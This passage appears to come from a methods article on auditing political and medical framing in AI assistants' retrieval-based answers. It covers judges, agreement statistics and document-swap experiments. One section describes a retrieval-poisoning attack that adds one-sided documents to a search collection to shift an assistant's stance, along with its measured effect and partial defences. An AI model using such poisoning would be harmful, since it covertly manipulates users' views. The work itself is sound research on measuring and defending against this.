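Loaded words are easy to count, and economists have long used them to score newspapers. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored Reddit comments by the phrases that each party used more often in Congress in 2021. The scores correlated only modestly with seven other measures of slant. The method scored about 59% of the Reddit users as neutral, but they had written only 18% of the comments. Someone who writes little has few chances to use a listed phrase, so the method may have missed some of these users' slant. It could miss the slant of a 120-word answer from an assistant for the same reason.

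An auditor can also list the facts in the sources and mark which ones the answer keeps. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists evaluate more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. Of the answers to the main set of questions, 14% had significant problems with missing context. For example, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate on China's exports but gave only one of the two opposing views.

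Omitting one number can change what the others mean. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. A fact-by-fact comparison would detect the missing 29, but not the error in an answer that keeps every number and blames the wrong party for them.

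### Why similar texts can have opposite framings

Measures of text similarity don't require a list of facts or categories. The simplest compare words. More advanced ones use a sentence transformer, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. An auditor could score an answer's similarity to each of its sources and conclude that the answer shares the framing of any source with a high score.

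The following sentences show the problem. The first two stand for opposed articles and the last two for possible answers.

- **Tenants' article:** "Landlords are forcing families out, and the rent cap would stop them."
- **Developers' article:** "The rent cap would stop landlords from building homes for families."
- **Answer 1:** "The rent cap would stop landlords from forcing families out."
- **Answer 2:** "The rent cap would stop landlords from building, so families lose out."

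The first answer has the tenants' framing and the second has the developers'. The Jaccard index, applied here to distinct words instead of pages, gives these scores:

| | Similarity to tenants' article | Similarity to developers' article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9/13 = 0.69 | 8/13 = 0.62 | +0.08 |
| Answer 2 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 9/14 = 0.64 | −0.14 |

An auditor who looked only at the developers' article would get 0.62 for the answer that contradicts it and 0.64 for the answer that agrees with it. Both scores are high because all the sentences are about landlords, families and a rent cap. Sentence transformers can recognize paraphrases but still have this problem. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, report that these models group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on the same topic.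 Training a model further on arguments for and against controversial claims improved the separation.

The remedy is to score the answer against an article from each side and use the difference between the scores. The shared topic raises both scores by a similar amount, so most of its effect cancels out. In the example, the difference has the right sign for both answers. The two articles should match in length, style and the facts they cover. If one is a short news report and the other a long essay, most answers will resemble the news report, whatever their framing. To check for this, the auditor can score answers that people consider neutral and see whether their average difference is close to zero.

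An auditor should report the two scores as well as their difference, because a difference near zero can mean that the answer contains both framings or neither. The scores are easier to interpret when they are based on Entman's elements than when they are based on word overlap. Of the three rent-cap answers from earlier, the first would score three for one framing and zero for the other, and the one about private contracts would score zero for both.

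Language-model judges can use the same two-sided comparison. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge reads an answer along with one left-wing and one right-wing response to the same request, then rates the answer from 1 (strongly left) to 5 (strongly right). A separate helpfulness score keeps a model from doing well by avoiding the question.

### Judges that drift toward what they read

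A language-model judge can answer specific questions, such as whether a text blames landlords for the loss of homes, and it costs far less than human coders. But if the judge reads the answer next to its source, the source may influence the score.

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, had eight models label tweets by their stance toward a target, such as Joe Biden or school closures. In some runs, the prompt also included background on the target from Wikipedia or a web search, or a version of the Wikipedia text edited to favor or oppose the target. The correct label depends only on the tweet, but the models' labels shifted toward the stance of the background.

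Nguyen and Kim measured this drift in four of the models with a net adoption rate. This is the share of tweets the model labels with the background's stance when it sees the background, minus the share it labels that way when it doesn't. If a model labels 40% of tweets "against" on its own and 47% after reading a critical text, the rate is 7 points. The average rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In all 12, more of the changes toward the background's stance were wrong than right.

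The effect on accuracy varied a lot. Macro F1, a score that gives rare and common labels equal weight, fell by up to 27.9 points for a small Llama model that read a slanted text, and by 18.3 points for Claude 3 Haiku with web search results on tweets about COVID-19. On tweets about politicians, several models' F1 scores rose. The largest Qwen model never lost more than about 6 points of plain accuracy. Telling models to use the background without adopting its stance did not solve the problem, and extra training on the task only reduced it. All eight models are now old, and newer judges may drift less.

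A judge's ratings may drift toward whichever source it sees beside the answer, and an auditor could mistake this drift for inherited framing. Suppose an assistant writes the same answer whether it reads the tenants' article or the developers' article. The judge may rate that answer as closer to the tenants when it sees their article, and closer to the developers when it sees theirs. The auditor would then wrongly report that the assistant had picked up each article's framing. To check for this, an auditor can show the judge one unchanged answer beside each article in turn, since any difference in the scores must then come from the judge.

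It is safer to have the judge read the answer alone and check it against a fixed list of framings from both articles, without knowing which article each framing came from. The judge then scores each article in a separate run. If the judge has to see both articles at once, as with the 1-to-5 scale, the auditor should run each comparison with the articles in both orders.

### Hiding the source and the condition

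The name of a source can influence a judge even when the text stays the same. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models from different developers how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on 24 topics. Each model rated every text under ten conditions, for 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the text to a person, sometimes with a stated nationality, or to a language model.

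When the prompt gave no author, average agreement was above 90%. When it attributed the same texts to "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models. It fell most for DeepSeek's model, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. That model's agreement with one text in favor of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". These scores measure agreement rather than framing, but a judge whose agreement depends on the stated author could easily change its framing scores too. Outlet names had a similar effect on citations in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

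Before the judge sees an answer, auditors should replace names such as Fox or CNN with neutral labels like "Outlet 1", which still let the judge tell whether the answer attributes a view to someone. They should also hide whether the assistant had left-leaning documents, right-leaning documents or none, and remove links and citation marks, which reveal that search was on. The length and style of an answer may still reveal the condition, so auditors can ask the judge to guess it. If the judge can often tell left-leaning from right-leaning documents, it may have recognized the framing itself, but auditors should make sure that no leftover name or date revealed the condition.

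Using judges from different developers helps because models from the same developer are likely to make similar mistakes. The three judges that Pastorino and Moosavi used were all GPT models, so a majority vote could not remove an error they shared. But models from different developers can share errors too. The high agreement ratings in Germani and Spitale's experiment suggest that the four developers' models have similar leanings on many contested topics. A mixed panel makes it easier to spot errors that only one judge makes, but only human labels can reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes.

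### How well people agree

Human coders also disagree about framing, so an auditor needs to know how much of their agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and each finds an adopted framing in 50 of them. By chance, they would agree on about 50 answers. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. That is 60% of the possible improvement over chance, but the coders still disagree on 20 answers.

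When a framing is rare, coders can agree on most answers and still often disagree about which ones contain it. If each coder finds the framing in 10 of 100 answers, they would agree on 82 by chance. A kappa of 0.6 then means that they agree on about 93 answers overall, but on only about six of the ten that each of them flagged.

Agreement values near 0.6 are common for framing. Pastorino and Moosavi report a kappa of 0.616 between their panel of models and expert labels. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) reports an average per framing of 0.49 for English sentences and 0.59 for German ones, using Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works with more than two coders. A kappa of 0.6 is usually good enough to compare averages over hundreds of answers, as long as the errors don't depend on the condition, but it is too low to conclude that an assistant adopted a framing in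 one particular answer.

Auditors should also check which formula a study used to correct agreement for chance. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the Russo-Ukrainian war, reports an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.71 between human coders. Its formula always sets chance agreement at one half, so 85.7% agreement becomes 2 × 0.857 − 1 = 0.71. In about two-thirds of all judgments, both coders marked a framing absent. If the two coders marked framings present at similar rates, ordinary kappa for the pooled judgments would be about 0.64.

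Training can improve agreement among coders. In Card and colleagues' project, coders agreed more on the main category of immigration articles once the guidelines had matured and the coders were getting regular feedback. They agreed much less on exactly which passages to mark, with alphas from 0.08 to 0.23. Two coders of a *Denver Post* editorial marked the same passages as economic, but one labeled the opening paragraph as policy and the other as public opinion. Card and colleagues consider many such disagreements legitimate, because readers also differ in what they take from a text. An auditor should therefore keep each coder's labels as well as the final verdict.

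Different teams can also apply the same rules with different strictness. In the EBU and BBC report, the share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact ranged from 1% to 17% across the participating broadcasters, even though the organizers had worked to align the ratings. Some of that range may reflect real differences between languages, and each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers to the main questions.

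### Correcting for a judge's known errors

Once people have labeled a sample, an auditor can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of answers with the framing that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of answers without it that the judge correctly leaves unflagged:

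corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and flags half of all answers. The corrected rate is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.33, so only a third of the answers have the framing.

The correction adds uncertainty. If coders labeled 100 answers with the framing and 100 without it, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a range of roughly 23% to 44% for this example, even if the judge scores a million more answers. About 90% of the variance comes from the answers without the framing, so coders should label more of those. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot sample to find where more labels would help most.

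Pastorino and Moosavi's correction can never produce a rate below 16.3% or above 77.8%, even for a system that frames everything or nothing.

Both corrections can fail if the judge is better at recognizing one side's framing. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but 2.0% of far-right ones. Suppose an assistant adopts the framing of its documents in 40% of answers, whichever side the documents take. The judge has a specificity of 0.9 for both sides, but a sensitivity of 0.9 for left framings and 0.6 for right ones. The judge would flag 42% of the answers based on left-leaning documents and 30% of those based on right-leaning ones. An auditor who corrects both rates with the average sensitivity of 0.75 would get 49% and 31%, which widens a false gap from 12 points to 18.

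*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyzes this problem for comparisons between models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 measures a judge's quality. For one judge grading answers to biology questions, this was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. In Fiedler's tests, using the same correction for two models could even reverse which one seemed better. An audit of framing should therefore use a separate human-labeled sample for each side and each assistant, and report the judge's quality for each.

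### Whether the answer adopts a view or reports it

A score for shared framing also needs to record whether the answer attributes the framing to someone or presents it as fact. In the EBU and BBC evaluation, 6% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact. For example, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", which was the opinion of the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra in the interview it used as a source.

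An answer can also attribute a view to the wrong speaker. Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's leader Viktor Orbán, although SVT says it had not criticized him. Coders should therefore mark a claim as "reported" only if the answer attributes it to the right speaker. The verb also matters because "builders point out that the cap stops construction" presents the claim as true, while "builders say" leaves it open.

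An auditor can code each framing as adopted, reported with the right speaker, reported with a wrong or vague speaker, or absent. The three invented answers would get these codes:

| Answer | Framing of the first article | Framing of the second article | Framing from neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cap would protect residents… Builders oppose it." | Adopted | Absent | Absent |
| "Tenants' groups say… Builders say…" | Reported, right speaker | Reported, right speaker | Absent |
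| "…how far a city should override private contracts." | Absent | Absent | Adopted |

The second article's framing counts as absent from the first answer because the answer says that builders object but not why. With separate codes, an auditor can also see changes that a total would hide. If new instructions make an assistant report framings that it used to adopt, the total may stay the same even though readers can now tell whose view they are getting.

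### Whether the answer discloses a source's interest

An answer can name its source and still hide something important about it, as when a chatbot cites a partisan website that looks like a local newspaper. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a way to record such cases. For each combination of question, source and answer, a coder makes four judgments:

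- **Relationship (I):** Does the source have a relevant tie to the subject, such as ownership or sponsorship?
- **Adoption (A):** Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- **Materiality (M):** Does the tie affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
- **Disclosure (D):** Does the answer disclose the tie adequately?

Each judgment is yes (1), no (0) or unresolved. If all four have an answer, the omission score is

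omission = I × A × M × (1 − D)

The score is 1 only if the tie exists, the answer adopts the claim, the tie matters, and the answer doesn't disclose the tie. If any of these four judgments is unresolved, the result is too. This rule keeps an auditor from treating a source as independent just because nobody found its owner. It could also leave many real cases undecided, because ownership is often hard to trace.

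The adoption requirement can miss undisclosed partisan ties. If an answer attributes a claim to The Alaska Navigator without mentioning the site's Republican ties, a coder could decide that the answer only reports the claim, and the omission score would be 0. An audit should therefore also record whether an answer discloses such ties when it only reports a source's views.

Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal with labels from people or with real web pages. They showed that their software applies the rule correctly to all 81 combinations of invented judgments, but they acknowledge that coders may be unable to judge materiality consistently. In the EBU and BBC project, Deutsche Welle's evaluator thought a Gemini answer about Nvidia read like a press release, and half of the answer's sources came from Nvidia. Coders could easily disagree about whether a visible link to Nvidia's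 website is enough disclosure.

### What counts as a balanced answer

These measures show which framings an answer contains, but calling the answer slanted requires a standard of balance. Researchers and developers use at least four. One is equal treatment of both sides, which is close to Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Li and colleagues compare a summary with its source documents. The Decoder appealed to scientific consensus when it criticized the Washington Post's test. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall let readers from both parties decide whether an answer is slanted.

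Suppose an assistant reads ten pages about a rent cap, eight of them about lost construction and two about displaced families, and most housing economists expect the cap to reduce construction. One answer is "Supporters say the cap would keep families in their homes. Opponents say it would stop new construction." Another is "Most economists expect the cap to slow construction, though it would protect some current tenants." In this invented case, most readers in both parties call the first answer fair and the second slanted.

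| Standard | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | Passes | Fails |
| Balance of the retrieved pages | Fails | Passes |
| Expert consensus | Fails | Passes |
| Readers across parties | Passes | Fails |

An auditor can easily measure whether an answer gives each side equal space, but someone has to decide which sides deserve it. Equal space can also make a fringe view look as well supported as an established one.

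Comparing an answer with the balance of the retrieved pages suits a study of summarizing because it shows what the assistant did with its material. But it can't reveal a slanted search. If all ten pages came from developers' websites, a one-sided answer that summarized them faithfully would pass.

Expert consensus works best for factual questions, because it can't settle whose interests should come first. It can also conflict with a newsroom's idea of neutrality. In an answer about climate change, Gemini wrote that it was "crucial" to limit the rise in global temperatures. Most climate scientists would agree, but the evaluator for the German broadcaster ARD marked the statement as editorializing, partly because Gemini seemed to attribute the view to ARD's own news program without linking to a specific report.

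Readers from different parties can judge the answers instead of the auditor. Stanford GSB reports that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also asked their participants what else they would ask the models, and added some of those questions to the study. But readers who haven't seen the sources can't easily notice what an answer leaves out.

No measurement can settle which of these standards is right, so auditors should choose one before they see the results and publish the underlying scores for readers who prefer another. When measuring inherited framing, they can avoid much of the dispute by changing the slant of the documents and comparing the answers from the two versions on the same scale. Moving the scale's midpoint shifts both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

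## What happens to the answer when the documents are changed

An auditor who finds the same framing in an answer and a source can test whether the framing came from the source by replacing that source. In a document swap, the auditor asks a model the same question twice, first with documents that favor one side and then with documents that favor the other, and keeps everything else the same. If the answer changes sides with the documents, the documents caused at least part of its slant.

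### How to measure transfer

Transfer is the change in the answer's slant divided by the change in the documents' slant:

transfer = (answer slant with documents A − answer slant with documents B) / (slant of documents A − slant of documents B)

Suppose slant runs from −1 (against the rent cap) to +1 (for it). The tenants' documents score +0.8 and the developers' documents −0.8, a change of 1.6. Averaged over many runs, the answers might look like this (all numbers are invented):

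| | Answer from tenants' documents | Answer from developers' documents | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 / 1.6 = 1 |
| Partial transfer | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 |
| No transfer | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 / 1.6 = 0 |
| Amplification | +1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 / 1.6 = 1.25 |

In the partial case, the two answers average +0.2, although the two sets of documents average 0. Something besides the documents, probably the model's own lean, moves the answers toward favoring the cap. Answers of +0.4 and −0.4 would also give a transfer of 0.5, but they average 0, which is consistent with a model that tones down any source. An auditor should therefore report the average of the two answers along with the transfer.

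The formula is an illustration, not an established measure. It requires documents and answers to be scored on the same scale. When the two sets of documents differ only slightly, small scoring errors can change the result a lot. The formula also assumes that answers change in proportion to the documents, which is often untrue of real models.

### Arguments for and against 107 issues

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) is a benchmark built from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments on both sides of public debates. The benchmark covers 107 issues, from gun control to whether golf is a sport, with 517 arguments in favor and 498 against, all written by people. A model receives no arguments, arguments for one side only, a 3:1 mix, or equal numbers for both sides, and then has to choose position A or B.

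The researchers asked each question in six neutral wordings, half of which gave the positions in reverse order. They used each wording 15 times, which produced 90 answers for each combination of issue and set of arguments. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and two versions of Llama 3.1. Two GPT-4o and two Grok 3 models answered questions on only ten issues on which the first five disagreed strongly.

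All nine models generally moved toward the arguments they read. On whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split when given no arguments. It favored removal in 100% of answers after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97.2% after reading only arguments against it. On a scale from −1 to +1, the transfer was about 0.97. When the arguments were mixed 3:1, the model favored removal in 93.3% of answers when most arguments were for removal, and opposed it in 59.4% when most were against. The transfer was again about 1, but the arguments for removal had much more effect than those against.

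One argument can outweigh several others, so an auditor who averages the slant of the documents can mispredict the slant of the answer. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it always took the negative side. After the researchers added a single argument in favor, it did so in only 6.7% of answers, although most of the arguments were still negative. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue where a single opposing argument moved their answers by more than 50 percentage points.

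Triedman and Shmatikov also calculate an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100, which counts only cases where a model's most common answer changes sides. A model can reach 100 only by switching sides in every condition, even when all the arguments support its original position. A model that started entirely on one side and then always followed the majority of its arguments would score just 33, if equal numbers of arguments did not change its answer. The highest score on the full set is 7.14, for Claude Opus 4, which may make the models look less responsive than they are.

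### Fixed positions, wrong-way shifts and refusals

In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, or 38.6%, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it read any arguments. Those positions are not necessarily strong, because the models had to pick a side. A baseline near 100% also leaves no room for supporting arguments to have a visible effect, so comparing the two one-sided conditions is more informative than comparing either with the baseline. Even so, each of the five models in the full test had some issues on which one-sided arguments didn't change its position at all.

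Some of the baselines may contain an error. On medical marijuana and space colonization, the models' average support was 83.3%, with little difference between models, and on the Iraq war it was 16.7%. These are five-sixths and one-sixth, the results expected if one of the six wordings had its A and B labels reversed. This is plausible because a language model wrote the wordings. On such an issue, a complete change from one side to the other would be measured as a change from 83.3% to 16.7%, so a transfer of 1 would be recorded as 0.67.

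Four models sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from the arguments they read. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favorable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one. But most of these shifts were small. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 13 of them, with an average size of 1.1 points, which is one answer out of 90. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how newer models revise probabilities when they get new evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash moved against the evidence in 5.0% to 6.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 7.9%, and the worst open-weight model in 24.8%. In most model configurations, most of these reversals were no larger than 10 points. The probabilities before and after the evidence came from separate runs, so chance variation probably explains many of the reversals.

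Claude Opus 4 had 26 wrong-way shifts, more than any other model, but it often refused to choose a side when given no arguments. It refused 83.3% of the time on gun control and 74.4% on reparations for slavery. When it was given arguments, even equal numbers for both sides, the refusals almost disappeared. Both positions' shares of the answers could then rise, so arguments against a policy could appear to increase support for it. An auditor should count refusals separately from neutral answers. A model that declines to take a side with search off may take one once it has documents, much as Grok did when Convovo asked it to pick candidates.

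The models answered with essentially a single letter, so the benchmark measures stance rather than framing. The forced choice probably also exaggerates transfer, since a model that only slightly favors one side can't give a mild answer.

### Free-text answers from newer models

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, let newer models write three to five sentences instead. They studied an attack in which someone adds accurate but one-sided documents to the collection an assistant searches. They wrote 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and used a language model to produce 294 documents for each side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and found that all 252 made claims supported by sources and clearly took the intended side.

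For each question, a search program picked five documents from a collection of more than 50,000 general texts plus the added ones. GPT-5-mini then labeled each answer as in favor (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1). Without added documents, Claude Opus 4.8's answers averaged +0.043. With two added documents per topic, the average was +0.115 when the documents were in favor and −0.129 when they were against. With seven per topic, the averages were +0.373 and −0.325.

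These averages look modest because few of the added documents reached the model. Even with seven per topic, the five documents it received included an average of only 1.74 added ones in the "for" version and 1.42 in the "against" version. If the remaining documents were balanced in both versions, the documents' slant changed by (1.74 + 1.42) / 5 = 0.63. Dividing each model's change by 0.63 gives a rough estimate of transfer:

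| Model | Documents added in favor | Documents added against | Rough transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 1.25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.65 |

The margin of error is about 0.25 either way, so only Gemma's transfer clearly differs from 1. Gemma also had the most blocked answers and refusals, which the averages leave out. The three labels may push the estimates up, because an answer based on two supportive documents and three neutral ones can count as fully in favor.

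For every model, the two scores average close to 0, but this doesn't rule out a political lean. Being in favor is a left-wing position on some topics and a right-wing position on others, so a model that leaned left on all of them could still average 0. To detect a political lean, an auditor would have to recode the answers from "for" and "against" to "left" and "right".

Yang and colleagues also tried to counteract the added documents. They told Claude Opus 4.8 that its material might be one-sided and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. In the versions with the most added documents, this instruction reduced the slant by 31% when those documents were in favor and by only 10% when they were against. Supplying two documents for each side and one neutral one worked much better, leaving scores of +0.153 and +0.038. A different selection method let through slightly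 fewer of the added documents against a position (0.90 per question instead of 0.99) but left the answers at −0.148. The slant apparently depended on whether the model also got documents from the other side. An auditor should therefore score everything the model reads, not just count the slanted documents.

This is strong evidence that documents can determine the stance of current models' answers, but the setup favored that result. The researchers told the models to use only the retrieved documents and to ground every substantive claim in them. An assistant with looser instructions could add opposing arguments from its training.

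### The same question answered from left, center and right

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, took sets of three real news articles on the same issue from AllSides, one each from the left, the center and the right. They wrote 1,907 questions that could be answered from any of the three articles in a set, and GPT-4o-mini answered each question from each article alone. The answers served as reference material for the study, but they also amount to a document swap, since only the article changes.

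They split the answers into about 71,400 single facts and checked which ones also appeared in an answer from another side. About 66% did. Another 27% appeared in only one side's answers but seemed neutral, and 7% were both one-sided and slanted, meaning that including them could sway a reader's interpretation. About a third of the facts therefore differed when the article changed, but the change can't account for all of that difference, because two answers from the same article would also differ somewhat.

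The 7% figure depends on a difficult judgment. When five people labeled a sample of 594 facts, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46, and the automatic labels for the full dataset agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.45. The questions also had to be answerable from all three articles, which excluded any that one side's coverage ignored.

In the main experiment, models got all three articles at once, as an assistant with balanced search results would. They still repeated many of the slanted facts. On a sample of 500 questions, these are the shares of neutral and slanted facts that appeared in the answers of four of the models:

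| Model | Neutral facts | Slanted, left | Slanted, right | Slanted, center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 51% | 58% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 46% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37% | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 51% | 64% | 65% |

All eight models in this comparison kept a larger share of the slanted facts than of the neutral ones, whichever side the slanted facts came from. This may be because slanted facts are more vivid or closer to the question. The comparison is also imperfect because the list of neutral facts merges overlapping statements from all three articles. But if the pattern holds, a model can read a balanced set of articles, favor neither side, and still select a more slanted set of facts than the articles contain. That would support the view that summarizing changes the framing.

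The evidence that models favor one side is weaker. In the full dataset, four models repeated slanted facts from the right more often than those from the center, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, but for each model the gap could be due to chance. Larger models repeated more slanted facts than smaller ones from the same family. Lai and colleagues tested no models newer than 2025 or larger than 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the models behind today's assistants.

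Asking for neutrality had mixed effects here too. Two kinds of instructions to be neutral lowered the density of slanted facts in the answers, but mainly because the answers included less information. With a brief instruction to be neutral, Llama 2 repeated slightly more of the slanted facts from every side than it did without one.

### Similarity to articles on COVID-19 treatments

In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) tried to detect framings that can't be placed on a scale from support to opposition. They collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, and others followed accepted medical standards.

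To find the discourses in these articles, the researchers first listed words that were unusually frequent in each group. They then looked for words that often occurred within four words of these, and kept the 500 strongest pairs per group. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups variables that tend to occur together, to find which pairs appeared in the same articles. Finally, for each of three factors, an expert read the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring articles and described what each set had in common.

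Four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B) answered questions about these subjects with and without passages from the articles. A sentence transformer then compared the answers with reference texts for the same discourse:

| Discourse | Average similarity without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of disputed treatments | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mental health in the pandemic | 0.73 | 0.83 |
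| Research ethics | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Comparison of treatments | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Statistical arguments for disputed drugs | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Sharing of data and research | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Salari and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the models' answers align with the ideology of the retrieved texts. The researchers told models that were given passages to use only those passages and ignore prior knowledge, so some increase in similarity was almost certain. They also didn't compare the answers with texts expressing the opposite view. The two ends of a factor aren't opposing views (the counterpart to endorsing disputed treatments is discussing mental health), and each set of answers was compared only with texts from its own end. An answer that used the passages to criticize hydroxychloroquine could therefore get a high similarity score.

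In one of the paper's examples, Gemini, given no passages, answered that hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin was not an effective treatment. When the researchers described one of the discourses to Gemini and asked it to answer in that style, still without passages, it reversed its stance and wrote that the combination "has shown promise". Yet across all the answers Gemini gave without passages, the new instructions lowered their similarity to the texts endorsing disputed treatments from 0.81 to 0.75, and to the statistical arguments for such drugs from 0.78 to 0.76. The scores cover many other answers, but a measure of ideology should have risen.

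A better test would use articles for and against hydroxychloroquine, the same questions and the same instructions, and score every answer against both sets.

Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, used the same articles and models to test five values of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Similarity was usually lowest at 0.1, the least random setting, but it differed little between there and the highest value, 0.9. Qwen, which had the highest scores, stayed above 0.85 at most settings and peaked at 0.864. The effect of temperature was statistically significant but much smaller than the effect of changing the instructions. In the test reported for GPT-4o-mini, instructions to stay neutral reduced the similarity.

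The temperature study has the same weaknesses as the first one, and it acknowledges that similarity scores may not be enough to assess ideology without human evaluation. It suggests that temperature is unlikely to explain a large difference between two answers, but keeping the setting constant is still worthwhile where the developer interface allows it.

### Source authority and false medical evidence

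If the pages supporting the rent cap come from universities and those opposing it come from anonymous forums, swapping them changes the authority of the sources as well as the slant. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied authority and the quality of the evidence separately. Four models first rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then saw a claim that contradicted its view. The stated source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4), and the evidence ranged from a pilot study with 24 people (level 1) to a randomized trial with 8,200 (level 4).

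Their measure, Trust Elasticity, resembles transfer:

Trust Elasticity = shift toward the contradicting claim / (authority level × evidence level)

On clearly false claims, such as that 5G networks damage human DNA, the averages ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5 9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qi and Lerman describe these averages as near zero and call the models immune, but a model that moved one point in all 16 combinations of source and evidence would average only 0.27, because the formula divides its shift by as much as 16. Llama's score is therefore consistent with a steady one-point shift. According to an appendix, all four models shifted by one to two points even on these claims when the source was the World Health Organization.

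The models moved more on claims that were exaggerated or too absolute, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day is no better than walking 7,500. For the absolute claims, average elasticity ranged from 0.14 for Qwen to 0.73 for Llama. This ranking is uncertain because each model wrote its own contradicting claims, and some may have written more persuasive ones. The main text reports no consistent tendency to move away from the evidence, but the appendix describes strong backfire. In the appendix, backfire seems to include any downward shift, even when the model started out agreeing with the claim and the evidence pointed down.

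On three claims, about fasting, the ketogenic diet and step counts, Grok 3's answers never moved further when weak evidence came from a more authoritative source. Authority did have an effect with other models and claims, so an auditor still has to match the sources and types of evidence on the two sides. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the names of news outlets also influenced which article models cited.

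In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found that false evidence had much more influence. They took 203 questions about medical treatments, along with reports of the trials that answer them, and replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say whether the treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome, or whether its effect was uncertain.

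The models were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the false treatments when they did not have the trial reports. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment. Even when the researchers encouraged the models to be skeptical, replacing the real treatment with a false one raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. In up to 80% of responses about toxic substances, the models' reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong. The pattern was similar when the models answered in free text.

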